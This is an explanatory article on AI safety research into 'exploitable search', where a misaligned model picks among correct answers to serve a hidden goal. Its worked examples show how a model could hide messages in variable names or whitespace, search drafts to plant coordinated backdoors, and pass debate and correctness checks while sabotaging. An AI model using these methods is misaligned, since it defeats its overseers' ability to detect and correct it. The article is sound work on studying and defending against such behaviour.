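# Unexploitable Search: Stopping a Misaligned AI from Misusing Its Choice Among Acceptable Answers

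## What is the exploitable search problem?

In AI safety, the exploitable search problem is the risk that an AI system with a hidden goal could pass every check on its answers while always choosing ones that help that goal. Many tasks that people give to AI systems, such as writing a program or recommending a line of research, have a very large number of good answers. Overseers can check that an answer is good, but their checks do not determine which good answer the system gives. Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving named the problem in *Unexploitable search* (2025). Both worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their safety.

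Suppose a company asks a model for a program that reassembles internet messages. Long messages travel in fragments numbered by position, and the program must sort and join them. A great many different programs would pass all the company's tests, but some of them also accept overlapping fragments, which lets an attacker tamper with the message. A misaligned model could deliberately leave the company open to a later attack by choosing one of these programs.

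Most of this example comes from an experiment in *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), in which the language model Kimi-2.6 wrote three such programs that all passed the full public test suite. Attacks then succeeded against them in 8 of 9, 8 of 9 and 6 of 7 conclusive attempts. The code sorted the fragments and joined them without checking for overlap, although the protocol note listed the rule. Under another condition, the same model wrote three programs that included the check, and only 2 of 27 attacks succeeded. The tests gave credit for correct reassembly but never for a refusal, so a perfect score was no evidence of safety.

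Nothing suggests that Kimi-2.6 left the check out on purpose. Lapses like this are common. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), 29.2% of the working programs from four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) failed a security test. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, cites a benchmark called BaxBench on which attacks succeed against around half of the correct programs. A company can catch such lapses once somebody writes the right test, but a model with a hidden goal would look for the features that nobody has thought to test.

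In Pfau and Irving's example, a research team asks a model which experiments to run first. Each piece of advice is sound, and a reviewer who checked it would agree. But the model has noticed something the team overlooked and never mentions it, even over fifty answers. In a talk a month earlier, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) described the same worry that a model whose answers are each reasonable could hide a whole direction of research from its users or prepare their codebase for later backdoors.

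### The basic concepts

Developers train a model partly by giving each answer a score, called the *reward*. The score may come from tests, from a person, or from a second model trained to predict what people approve of. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The *visible reward* is the score an answer gets in training and checking, as opposed to anything the model may value that its overseers cannot see.

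Training produces a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible answer to a question some probability. A trained model asked twice for the same program may therefore write two different versions. When many answers earn the same reward, the reward does not determine how the policy divides probability among them. If a secure program and an insecure one earn the same reward, a policy that always writes the insecure one scores as well as a policy that always writes the secure one.

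A *misaligned* model has goals at odds with those its developer and users intend. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, give the example of goals like subverting human oversight and gaining power, and note that researchers disagree about how likely such goals are to arise. The exploitable search problem starts from the assumption that the model is misaligned. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed case. Two of the four were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, which have since had more capable successors. A test for sabotage is also probably better at catching spoiled work than a long series of acceptable answers that lean in one direction.

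*Scalable oversight* is the problem of giving a model accurate feedback when the people who judge its work have limited skill and time. This is especially hard when the model is better at the work than they are. One proposed method is debate, in which two models argue over an answer and a human judges the argument.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, and AISI has adapted them to AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after its development, whereas safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards.

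The distinction between low and high stakes comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021), he calls a situation *low-stakes* when no small number of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour over a long period counts. Developers can then keep collecting data and retraining the model, and its behaviour will change before it does anything irreversible. In a *high-stakes* setting, a few bad actions, or even one, can be catastrophic, and retraining comes too late.

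Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the largest difference in value one decision can make, and let k be the number of decisions the model makes before developers can retrain it on what it has done. The setting is low-stakes when ρk, the most damage the model can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. The goal is for the total loss over T decisions, relative to an aligned model, to grow no faster than ρk√T, so that the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero as T grows.

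### The problem as Pfau and Irving state it

Pfau and Irving write that on low-stakes, under-specified tasks, "a misaligned AI can get away with optimizing ...". A task is under-specified when the request and its checks leave some features of the answer open. These features are called free parameters, and examples include which library a program uses, the order of its steps, and which of several sound experiments comes first. A cross-query objective is a hidden goal that the model pursues through many answers, each harmless on its own.

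Exploitable search is a concern even in low-stakes settings, where developers can correct mistakes, because retraining corrects a model only where its answers score badly, and these answers score well. Christiano's argument assumes a score that captures every effect of a decision, while real scores capture only what the checks test for. He did acknowledge that even in a world where big changes happen slowly, the situation could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand". The same misuse can happen when stakes are high, but Pfau and Irving think any guarantee strong enough to exclude every single vulnerability would probably solve this problem too.

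Pfau and Irving describe two ways a misaligned model could do harm through its choice among correct programs. It might prefer programs that give later attackers more opportunities. It might also use its choices to carry a hidden message, which is called steganography. If two variable names are equally good, one can stand for 0 and the other for 1, and a later copy of the model could read the message. The number of acceptable versions grows quickly with the length of the answer. A program with twenty independent two-way choices that no check detects has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, acceptable versions. Pfau and Irving propose randomizing the choice among acceptable answers in a way that does little or nothing to advance a hidden goal. They call such a method *unexploitable search*.

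Exploitable search differs from ordinary error because the model's answers are right. It also differs from reward hacking, in which the model fools the check. In a case from *AI Finds A Way* (2026), for example, a code-writing model added misleading comments, and the AI evaluator graded the comments instead of the code. In exploitable search, the check works and the answer deserves its score. Sandbagging is different again, because the model does worse work than it could, while in exploitable search the work is as good as any the checks can recognise. Critics of Pfau and Irving dispute whether the research-advice example is exploitable search rather than sandbagging.

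According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the loopholes in tests that allow reward hacking are now a leading concern among people who build evaluations. But closing a loophole doesn't affect a model that never used one. Pfau and Irving see an overlap between exploitable search and multi-step reward hacking, in which a model sets up a high score over several steps. MONA, a training method designed to address that problem, uses short-sighted rewards so that the model gains nothing from a long plan, whereas Pfau and Irving rely on randomness.

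### Where the problem came from

AISI published its research agenda on 6 May 2025, and the next day its alignment team explained its method in *UK AISI's Alignment Team* (2025). The team takes a proposal for aligning AI systems, sketches the safety case a developer would need before relying on it, and looks for claims nobody can yet support. It then tries to turn each gap into a well-defined problem and fund specialists in fields such as complexity theory or game theory to work on it.

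Debate was the first proposal to get this treatment. Buhl and colleagues imagined an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model as a research agent. Developers send it questions that would take a person perhaps 5 to 15 days to answer. The agent works on them in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The safety case has four steps: training has taught the agent to play the debate game well; an agent that plays well is mostly correct; further training during use keeps its error rate low; and at that error rate, in this setting, it cannot do unacceptable harm. Buhl and colleagues do not think the argument is strong with current techniques, and they wrote the sketch to find out what was missing.

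Unexploitable search first appears there in a footnote. A paper from the agent could make true but subtly misleading claims or frame its question badly, and a debate over whether the paper contains untrue claims might miss both problems. Debating each of the agent's actions along the way would reduce this risk, but Buhl and colleagues thought other methods might be needed to catch "individually innocuous but cumulatively harmful errors", and said they were working on unexploitable search for that purpose. Resetting the datacentre also helps, because it gives the agent fewer chances to coordinate between runs, but it may not be enough. Buhl and colleagues concede that separate runs might coordinate without contact, since the same underlying system produces them all.

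The alignment team lists unexploitable search as both a theoretical and an empirical open problem. The theoretical problem is to define the term precisely. The team expects the number of valid answers to an open-ended request to grow exponentially with its length, and wants a procedure that samples from them with the right kind of randomness. The empirical problem is to test existing training methods on datasets that combine an ordinary task with a hidden adversarial objective. In August 2025, AISI invited outside researchers to work on the problem through the Alignment Project, its funding programme. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists it among questions on which the institute knew of no prior work, including whether anyone could write a simple benchmark that reveals the failure.

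### Why AI research makes it pressing

A good part of the hypothetical research agent in the debate sketch now exists. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic described a project in which Claude agents worked on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours and designed every experiment themselves. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people still chose the problem and the scoring rubric.

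One of Anthropic's measurements closely resembles the research-advice example. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The judge preferred the model's idea 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic picked moments where the human choice had room for improvement, so these figures do not show that models have better research judgement overall, but they do show why a research team would start asking models for advice.

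METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative, as they disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

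As AI does more work, each piece gets less human attention. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it, and a Claude reviewer already reads proposed changes before they are merged. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service. But it looks for defects, and a misaligned model could choose an acceptable answer for a hidden purpose without introducing any. Some of the work the reviewer reads will shape the next generation of models, where a misaligned model would have the most to gain from the choices its overseers leave open.

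## How much can a model gain by choosing among acceptable answers?

How much a misaligned model can gain depends on how many acceptable answers a request has and what fraction of them serve the model's goal. Calculating the gain first requires a formal statement of the problem.

### The formal model

In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving represent a task by a set X of inputs, the requests a model might receive, and a set Y of outputs, the answers it might give. The visible reward R: X×Y→[0,1] gives each answer y to a request x a score between 0 and 1. A probability distribution μ over X describes how often each request comes up. An agent A gives the answer A(x) to the request x, and its average visible reward over requests drawn from μ is E_{x∼μ} R(x, A(x)).

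For most real tasks, nobody can find the best answer efficiently. Pfau and Irving therefore compare agents with A\*, an agent whose average reward is near the best achievable. They require any remedy to produce agents whose average reward is within a small tolerance ε of A\*'s. If A\* averages 0.95 and ε is 0.01, an average of 0.94 is good enough.

The tolerance gives a misaligned model more freedom in choosing answers than exact ties would. It can lose 0.01 in score on every answer or give a worthless answer to one request in a hundred, and its average score will be about the same. Overseers who look at individual scores can find the worthless answers, but small losses on every answer are much harder to tell from ordinary imperfection.

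Pfau and Irving formalise both harms described earlier, favouring answers that help an attacker and hiding messages. A misaligned agent might try to raise a *secret objective* S, a second reward function unknown to the overseers, while keeping its average reward up. S could be high for programs that accept overlapping message fragments, for instance. For a cross-query objective, S has to score a whole series of answers.

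Or the agent might try to send a message. It holds some extra bits z that have nothing to do with the request, such as a password it came across in an earlier job, and it picks y so that someone who reads y can work out z. Pfau and Irving measure this by *channel capacity*, a quantity from Claude Shannon's information theory: the largest number of bits per answer that a reader can reliably recover when both sides use the best possible code. For a fixed request,

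C = max I(z; y), where I(z; y) = H(y) − H(y | z),

and the maximum runs over the possible distributions of z. H(y) is the entropy of the answer, which is how unpredictable it is, in bits, to a reader who does not know z. H(y | z) is the unpredictability that remains once the reader knows z. A model that ignores z sends nothing, however varied its answers are. A model that lets z settle every detail has H(y | z) = 0, and with N acceptable answers to choose from it can reach C = log₂N.

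### Does blocking hidden messages also block a secret objective?

Pfau and Irving care mainly about S, but it is hard to prove anything about a function that nobody has seen. Channel capacity can be defined without reference to S. They argue that a guarantee about capacity would roughly imply one about S, because a model that cannot use its answers as a high-capacity channel will have difficulty optimising other functions.

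A model can steer its answers towards any goal it likes only if those answers can carry information. Such a model could toss a coin before answering, then pursue one goal on heads and a different goal on tails. Anyone who can tell the two kinds of answer apart learns how the coin landed, so the answers carry information.

The argument fails for a model whose goal never changes. If the model writes the same insecure program every time, its answer carries no information about z but still serves S perfectly. A capacity limit therefore has to cover everything training would let a model do, not just what one trained model does. Even then, the limit protects people only if the answers it still allows are mostly harmless, which is not the case when training pushes every model towards the same bad answer.

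Bits are also a poor measure of value. Suppose a company allows two encryption libraries, both of which pass its checks, and the model knows that one has a flaw nobody else has found. The choice carries at most one bit, but the model picks the flawed library every time, while a coin toss would pick it half the time. If that library protects the company's backups, that bit is worth a great deal. Choosing variable names in the same program might offer hundreds of bits that do nothing for S.

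A limit on the average bits per answer can also allow a rare, deliberate choice. Picking a specific answer out of 1,000 takes log₂1,000, or about 10 bits. A model that does this once every 100 answers and chooses at random the other 99 times uses only 0.1 bits per answer on average.

Pfau and Irving's "roughly" matters because low capacity limits how reliably a model can bring about outcomes that would otherwise be unlikely, but not how much harm one of those outcomes does. A bound based on KL divergence makes the limit on reliability exact.

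### Two worked examples

Suppose every request has 1,000 acceptable answers that no check can tell apart, and a model and its reader have numbered them from 0 to 999. The model can send the number 417 by giving answer 417. Each answer carries about 9.97 bits, so 100 answers carry about 997 bits, or about 125 bytes. That is enough for a sentence of about 125 characters or seven 128-bit encryption keys.

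The two sides don't need a numbered list if they agree on a rule that turns any text into a number from 0 to 7. The sender drafts acceptable answers until one gives the right number, which takes eight drafts on average and sends three bits. Each further bit doubles the average number of drafts, so sending ten bits in one answer would take about 1,000. But a model that writes a program with twenty functions can hide three bits in each, and send 60 bits with about 160 short drafts.

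Real answers may give a model much more freedom than this. Pfau and Irving think it might reach thousands of bits per answer in practical applications, because a model can vary whitespace, comments and variable names across hundreds of lines of code. At 1,000 bits per answer, one program can carry the whole 125 bytes.

The second example concerns a secret objective. Suppose 1 in 1,000 acceptable answers serves S, and the model can recognise such an answer but cannot write one to order. It drafts N independent candidates and submits one that serves S if it has one. Its chance of success is

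1 − (1 − p)^N, with p = 0.001.

The chance that at least one draft serves S is 0.1% with one draft, 9.5% with 100, 63% with 1,000 and 95% with 3,000. Because the drafts are independent, there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 drafts serves S. Over 100 requests, a model that writes 1,000 drafts for each serves S about 63 times, compared with an average of 0.1 times for a model that submits one random draft per request.

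The gap widens when S needs several answers to fit together. Suppose a backdoor works only if ten programs each contain a feature found in 1 in 1,000 acceptable versions. Random choice produces all ten with probability 10⁻³⁰. With 1,000 drafts per program, the model succeeds about 1% of the time, and with 5,000 drafts about 93%.

These figures apply to a model that can only search. A more capable model that knows which feature it wants can write it directly into a single draft. Searching also uses computing time, which a developer can meter. Either way, the freedom to choose helps the model only where it can tell which answers serve S.

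### The BADA55 curves

Cryptographers used the same formula well before anyone applied it to AI. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016) applies it to a person choosing a public standard. If a share p of the candidates has a secret weakness, someone with N candidates to choose from can find a weak one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to Np when Np is small.

These standards specify elliptic curves, which most cryptographic applications now rely on. Two parties who want to communicate privately do their calculations on a curve defined by an equation with very large coefficients, and almost everyone uses one of a few published curves. The standards exclude the kinds of curve that researchers know how to break, but whoever picked a published curve may have known of another weakness and kept it secret.

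Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, worked out how much freedom such a person has. Writing from the saboteur's viewpoint, they searched for curves that obeyed the publicly accepted rules for choosing curves and also contained a harmless marker, which stood in for a secret weakness. The marker was the characters BADA55 in a coefficient written in base 16.

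Several older standards require a curve coefficient to be computed from a published starting value, called a seed, using a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably. Their publishers call the resulting coefficient "verifiably random". But users can check only that the seed gives the coefficient, and whoever chooses the seed can try as many as they like. The BADA55 Research Team generated about 2⁵⁰ curves (roughly a million billion) in about two days on 41 graphics processors. It picked three whose coefficients began with BADA55EC, which happens by chance about once in 4 billion.

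The German consortium Brainpool tried to remove this freedom by deriving its seeds from mathematical constants such as π and e, which cryptographers call "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers". Bernstein and colleagues listed the decisions that remained: 17 constants and their reciprocals, about three ways of extracting digits from a constant, ten hash functions, nine ways of adding a counter, twelve combinations of input length and byte order, and eight ways of dividing the seeds between the two coefficients. Each option has a respectable justification, and together they give about a million different procedures. The marker appears somewhere in a coefficient about once in 131,000 curves, so a million procedures should yield about eight curves with the marker, and the team found several.

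The team presented one of these curves, whose seed came from cos(1), as an improvement on Brainpool's. Johannes Merkle, who co-wrote Brainpool's specification, objected that cos(1) was an arbitrary choice and that π and e are far more prominent constants. The team then produced a second curve from e, which also contained the marker (BADA55 Research Team, *New VPR curves*, 2015).

Bernstein and colleagues also examined two stricter rules. One takes the smallest coefficients that meet the stated requirements, and the other takes the fastest curve that meets them.

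| Rule for choosing the curve | Curves left to the chooser | Freedom in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient is the hash of a published seed | About 2⁵⁰ in two days of computing | 50, and more with more computing |
| Seed comes from a mathematical constant | About 2²⁰ computed, over 2³⁰ possible | 20 to 30 |
| Smallest coefficients that meet the requirements | 294,912 | 18 |
| Fastest curve that meets the requirements | Fewer than 960 | Under 10 |

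The fastest-curve rule leaves about as many choices as the 1,000 answers in the worked example. If a weakness affects 1 in 1,000 curves, a chooser with 960 to pick from would find a weak one about 62% of the time. Bernstein and colleagues knew of no proposal that left only one curve.

In their experience, people shown a single procedure noticed only a few of the decisions behind it and could not imagine that there could be a million alternatives. Overseers who read one well-written program are in much the same position. They see a reasonable choice of library and order of steps, but not the other programs the model could have written.

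A good explanation for a choice does not help much either. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the widely used elliptic curves standardized by the US agency NIST, and nobody outside the NSA knew where the seeds came from. Jerry Solinas of the NSA later told researchers that the seeds were hashes of a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but he could not remember the exact wording, and nobody has recovered it. Bernstein and Lange (2024), in *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography*, point out that finding the phrase would not show that the NSA chose the seeds honestly, since a saboteur could have searched through the far more than a billion plausible phrases of that kind.

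Bernstein and colleagues measured how much freedom people have to choose among acceptable options when writing a standard. They do not claim that anyone sabotaged a standard, and the secret weakness in their study is hypothetical, but the measurement of freedom applies well to AI. In one respect an AI model has more freedom, because people who write a standard choose once, in public, and expect questions, while a coding model chooses thousands of times a day and hardly anyone asks why it put one function before another.

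### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

The hidden-message example assumed that sender and reader had agreed on a code. Work on *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, suggests that a trait can pass from one model to another without an agreed code. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, for example, and then ask it to continue short lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. Then they train a "student", which starts from the same base model, on the remaining replies. The student never sees the instruction about owls, but it often starts to name the owl as its favourite animal.

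Any list of numbers in the right format counts as a good reply, so the model can choose the numbers freely. A reply of ten numbers, each between 0 and 999, can take 10³⁰ forms, which is about 100 bits of freedom. A training set of 10,000 such replies has about a million bits, which the experiment uses very inefficiently to pass on a liking for one animal.

According to Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals (cat, penguin, panda and phoenix) in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that models can also pick up violent tendencies this way.

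Later experiments gave mixed results on how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues reproduced it with more animals, but it depended heavily on the context. They trained a Qwen student on data from a wolf-loving teacher, with Qwen's standard opening instruction in place. Under the best training settings they tried, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same instruction, up from 8.9% before training, but in only 12.9% without the instruction. They found no effect in Llama 3.1. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and none for a more complex belief such as "AI is superior to humans". *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), however, found strong transfer of a liking for cats in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

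Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a model through a small add-on instead of changing all its parameters. When they trained all the parameters, the effect disappeared. Feng and colleagues dispute this. They trained students on 25,800 replies from a cat-loving teacher. Students named the cat as their favourite animal 3% of the time when all their parameters were trained, and 87% of the time when trained with the smallest possible add-on. But training all the parameters also passed on the trait when the student had far more data, and penalties that held a student near its starting point made transfer stronger. They attribute this to a general preference for simple solutions, which LoRA, penalties and extra data all encourage. The 87% is a best case, because they report each set-up at the training speed that produced the strongest effect.

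The instruction about cats or owls shifted the probabilities of the teachers' numbers, and the students learned that shift. The experiments show that a dataset can change the model trained on it even when every item passes a filter. None of these teachers was trying to send anything, so the experiments do not show that a model can exploit this effect on purpose. In October 2026 Anthropic showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

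Two variants come closer to exploitable search, because they influence the student only through selection. One is *logit-linear selection*, which Feng and colleagues also tested. It starts from an existing collection of questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The researchers measure how much more an instruction such as "you love cats" makes a teacher favor the preferred answer over the rejected one. They keep the pairs where this effect is largest and train a student on them. In many of the cases Feng and colleagues tried, the student acquired the preference in the instruction, even though nobody wrote any new text.

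Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed a model's stated favourite animal without using a teacher model. They generated lists of uniformly random numbers, estimated how much training on each number would push a model towards naming a particular animal, and then trained a fresh copy on the same lists while skipping some of the numbers. The numbers that worked best varied between models, and even between training runs of the same model with different random seeds. A model trying to influence its successor in this way would need detailed knowledge of how its developer was going to train the successor.

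## Why does a guarantee of honesty not cover the choice?

Honesty training is an obvious way to try to stop a model from hiding a goal from its overseers, and the most developed theory of how to do it concerns debate. Researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, a model that plays a debate game well answers nearly all questions correctly. But when a question has several correct answers, these proofs do not determine which one the model gives.

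### Debate as a training game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training a model by having two copies of it argue. Both copies see the same question, and each states an answer, though the answers may match. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one copy gains exactly what the other loses, so each benefits from exposing the other's mistakes. After training, developers can skip the argument and use the model's opening answer.

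In an example from Irving and colleagues, a person asks two copies of an AI where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of dispute to a point that is easy to settle, without weighing every argument for both places. The method relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, Irving and colleagues hope that both copies will try to tell the truth at every equilibrium, meaning any pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

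The theorem about debate replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm and gives the debaters unlimited computing power. With the best possible play, debate correctly answers every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ is one such problem. Alice states a total and a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, picks a wrong one. They repeat this with that half, and after about 100 halvings a single number is left, which the judge checks for primality.

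### The obfuscated arguments problem

Real models have limited computing power, and a dishonest debater can exploit that. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates with human debaters and judges, some on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two primes. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. One of those statements is false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to say which one, and that is extremely hard. As the debate moves to smaller ranges, nearly every range the judge might look at contains no factor. They conclude that when debaters have limited power, a judge can essentially trust only what they have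 the resources to verify.

*Doubly-efficient* debate avoids the problem. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the debater arguing for the correct answer always has the larger expected payoff, even with limited computing time. But the debaters must write out their complete argument in a form that people can judge, which for a large program would mean explaining every piece of the code. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), protocols of this kind covered only limited classes of problems, and it remained in doubt whether debate could break down highly complex ones, as originally hoped.

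### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question and breaks her case into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then picks one subclaim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this for a fixed number of rounds, and human judgement settles the last one. When Alice correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error, she gains in proportion to its size and Bob loses the same amount.

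Bob no longer needs to find a hidden flaw, only to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks, Bob's estimate is probably off by only 0.1, so she gains very little. Her remaining reward comes at the start of the game, and she tends to receive it when her answer agrees with Bob's own estimate. Bob can make his estimates accurate enough that, on average, Alice can't tell them from the truth, so this reward depends on how often her answer is right.

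The proof assumes provability, meaning that the model can correctly answer every subclaim its argument uses, and stability, meaning that small errors in the subclaims cause only small errors in the conclusion. If errors of size e in the subclaims can shift the conclusion by at most c × e, the argument is stable with factor c. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two thirds of published studies. Overturning that majority would take serious flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies, so the argument has a factor of 4. A long mathematical proof is much less stable, because one wrong step can invalidate it. When Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her case, so the developers lose a useful answer but don't accept a false one.

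If both assumptions hold on nearly all questions, then at every approximate equilibrium

P[Alice's answer is correct] > 1 − 5ε.

The equilibrium here is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it. Each assumption must hold on "nearly all" questions, which means that with d + 1 rounds of debate it may fail on at most a share ε/c^(d+1) of them. For ε = 0.01, c = 4 and d = 5, the theorem guarantees that more than 95% of answers are correct if each assumption fails on no more than about 2.4 questions in a million.

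Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their definition of stability in a July 2026 revision. Barnes was impressed by the technical work in Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) but did not think the protocol solved the examples that had first revealed the obfuscation problem. Nobody knows how many of the questions people care about have stable arguments.

### From a theorem to a safety case

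In the debate safety case introduced earlier, a result of this kind supports the second of the four steps, that an agent which plays the game well is mostly correct. Buhl and colleagues state this more precisely as the claim that, at any approximate equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a share ε′ of cases. To support it, they imagine a process that writes out every possible argument and counterargument, with a judge at the end of every branch. This process would be wholly impractical to run, but they expect that it would mostly reach the truth and that a good debate protocol should give almost the same answers. While the agent is in use, developers keep its error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε, by holding debates about its answers and actions and retraining it on the results.

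The last step is to show that the remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm. Sabotaging a piece of research takes some number of bad actions, so developers must show that the agent won't take that many in one run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1% and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If errors occur at random, about one run in nine million will have ten or more. Buhl and colleagues also assume that every error does as much damage as possible, because they cannot tell where the judges will fail.

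They also show that the total loss over T decisions is at most of the order of ρk√T + ρε′T, where ρ is again the largest possible loss from one decision. The first term is Christiano's low-stakes bound, and the second accounts for the errors that remain at equilibrium. With ε′ = 0.001 and a million decisions, the second term allows for 1,000 wrong decisions, each with a loss of ρ. A correct answer adds nothing to this term, whatever the model's purpose in choosing it.

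### Four correct answers

A toy game shows what the bound leaves out. Suppose a question has six possible answers, where 1 to 4 are correct and 5 and 6 are wrong. Alice gives an answer, and Bob argues against it if he can find a flaw. The judge never makes a mistake and gives Alice 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Bob's score is the negative of Alice's.

Alice's policy gives the six answers probabilities p₁ to p₆, and her average visible reward is

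R = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄.

This reaches its maximum of 1 whenever p₅ and p₆ are both zero, however she divides probability among the other four answers. She could choose among those four at random, always give answer 3, or give answer 2 on weekdays and answer 4 at weekends. Each of these policies is an equilibrium, because Alice cannot score more than 1 and Bob has no valid objection to a correct answer.

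Suppose that answer 3 serves a secret objective S and the others do not. Choosing at random serves S a quarter of the time, while always giving answer 3 serves it every time. Both policies have R = 1, so a theorem that every equilibrium is correct holds equally for both. In debate, or any other game that rewards only correctness, every correct answer earns the same reward, so no proof about the game's equilibria can favour one correct answer over another.

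Over 100 questions of this kind, a model that always picks the answer serving S will serve S 100 times, compared with an average of 25 if it chose at random. An error bound of 5% barely affects this, although it would limit a model that could serve S only through wrong answers to at most five times.

Retraining corrects only answers that score badly, so a model that starts out preferring answer 3 gets no signal to stop. Bob has no reason to object either, since serving S doesn't make answer 3 wrong. Developers could reward him for pointing out that it serves S, or ask an honest model about its own answer, but then the judge would be scoring something other than correctness.

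Real answers rarely score exactly the same. In the vacation example, where a judge compares two destinations, a perfect player should choose Alaska if it is even slightly better than Bali. But the theorem covers approximate equilibria, in which a player may fall slightly short of the best score. If the four answers scored 1, 0.999, 0.998 and 0.997 and the allowed shortfall were 0.01, always giving the worst answer would still be an approximate equilibrium.

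Irving and colleagues considered whether agents might use information from earlier debates. They argued that this doesn't change optimal play, because a player who treats each debate separately does at least as well. So Alice gains no visible reward by coordinating her answers across questions, but she loses none either, which lets her pursue a cross-query objective.

### Yes-or-no questions and open-ended requests

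The prover-estimator theorem does not strictly apply to the toy game, because it covers only yes-or-no questions with exactly one correct answer. To use it on an open-ended request, developers have to turn the request into a yes-or-no question about something the model has already produced. Buhl and colleagues suggest questions such as "is this answer true?" for the agent's work. If a company asks for a program and four programs are correct, "yes" is the right verdict on all four. The theorem limits how often the verdict is wrong, but it does not limit which of the four Alice picks, because she picks before the debate begins.

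Some freedom remains inside the debate too, because Alice chooses how to break her case into subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an unsolved problem that debaters might hide information in these subclaims, citing Pfau and Irving. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) examine this problem in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. Debaters who reach a correct verdict can still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order, and can use these choices to pursue hidden objectives. In a form of debate with cross-examination, Holland and colleagues measured a trade-off between success at the task and how much the transcript reveals about a hidden variable.

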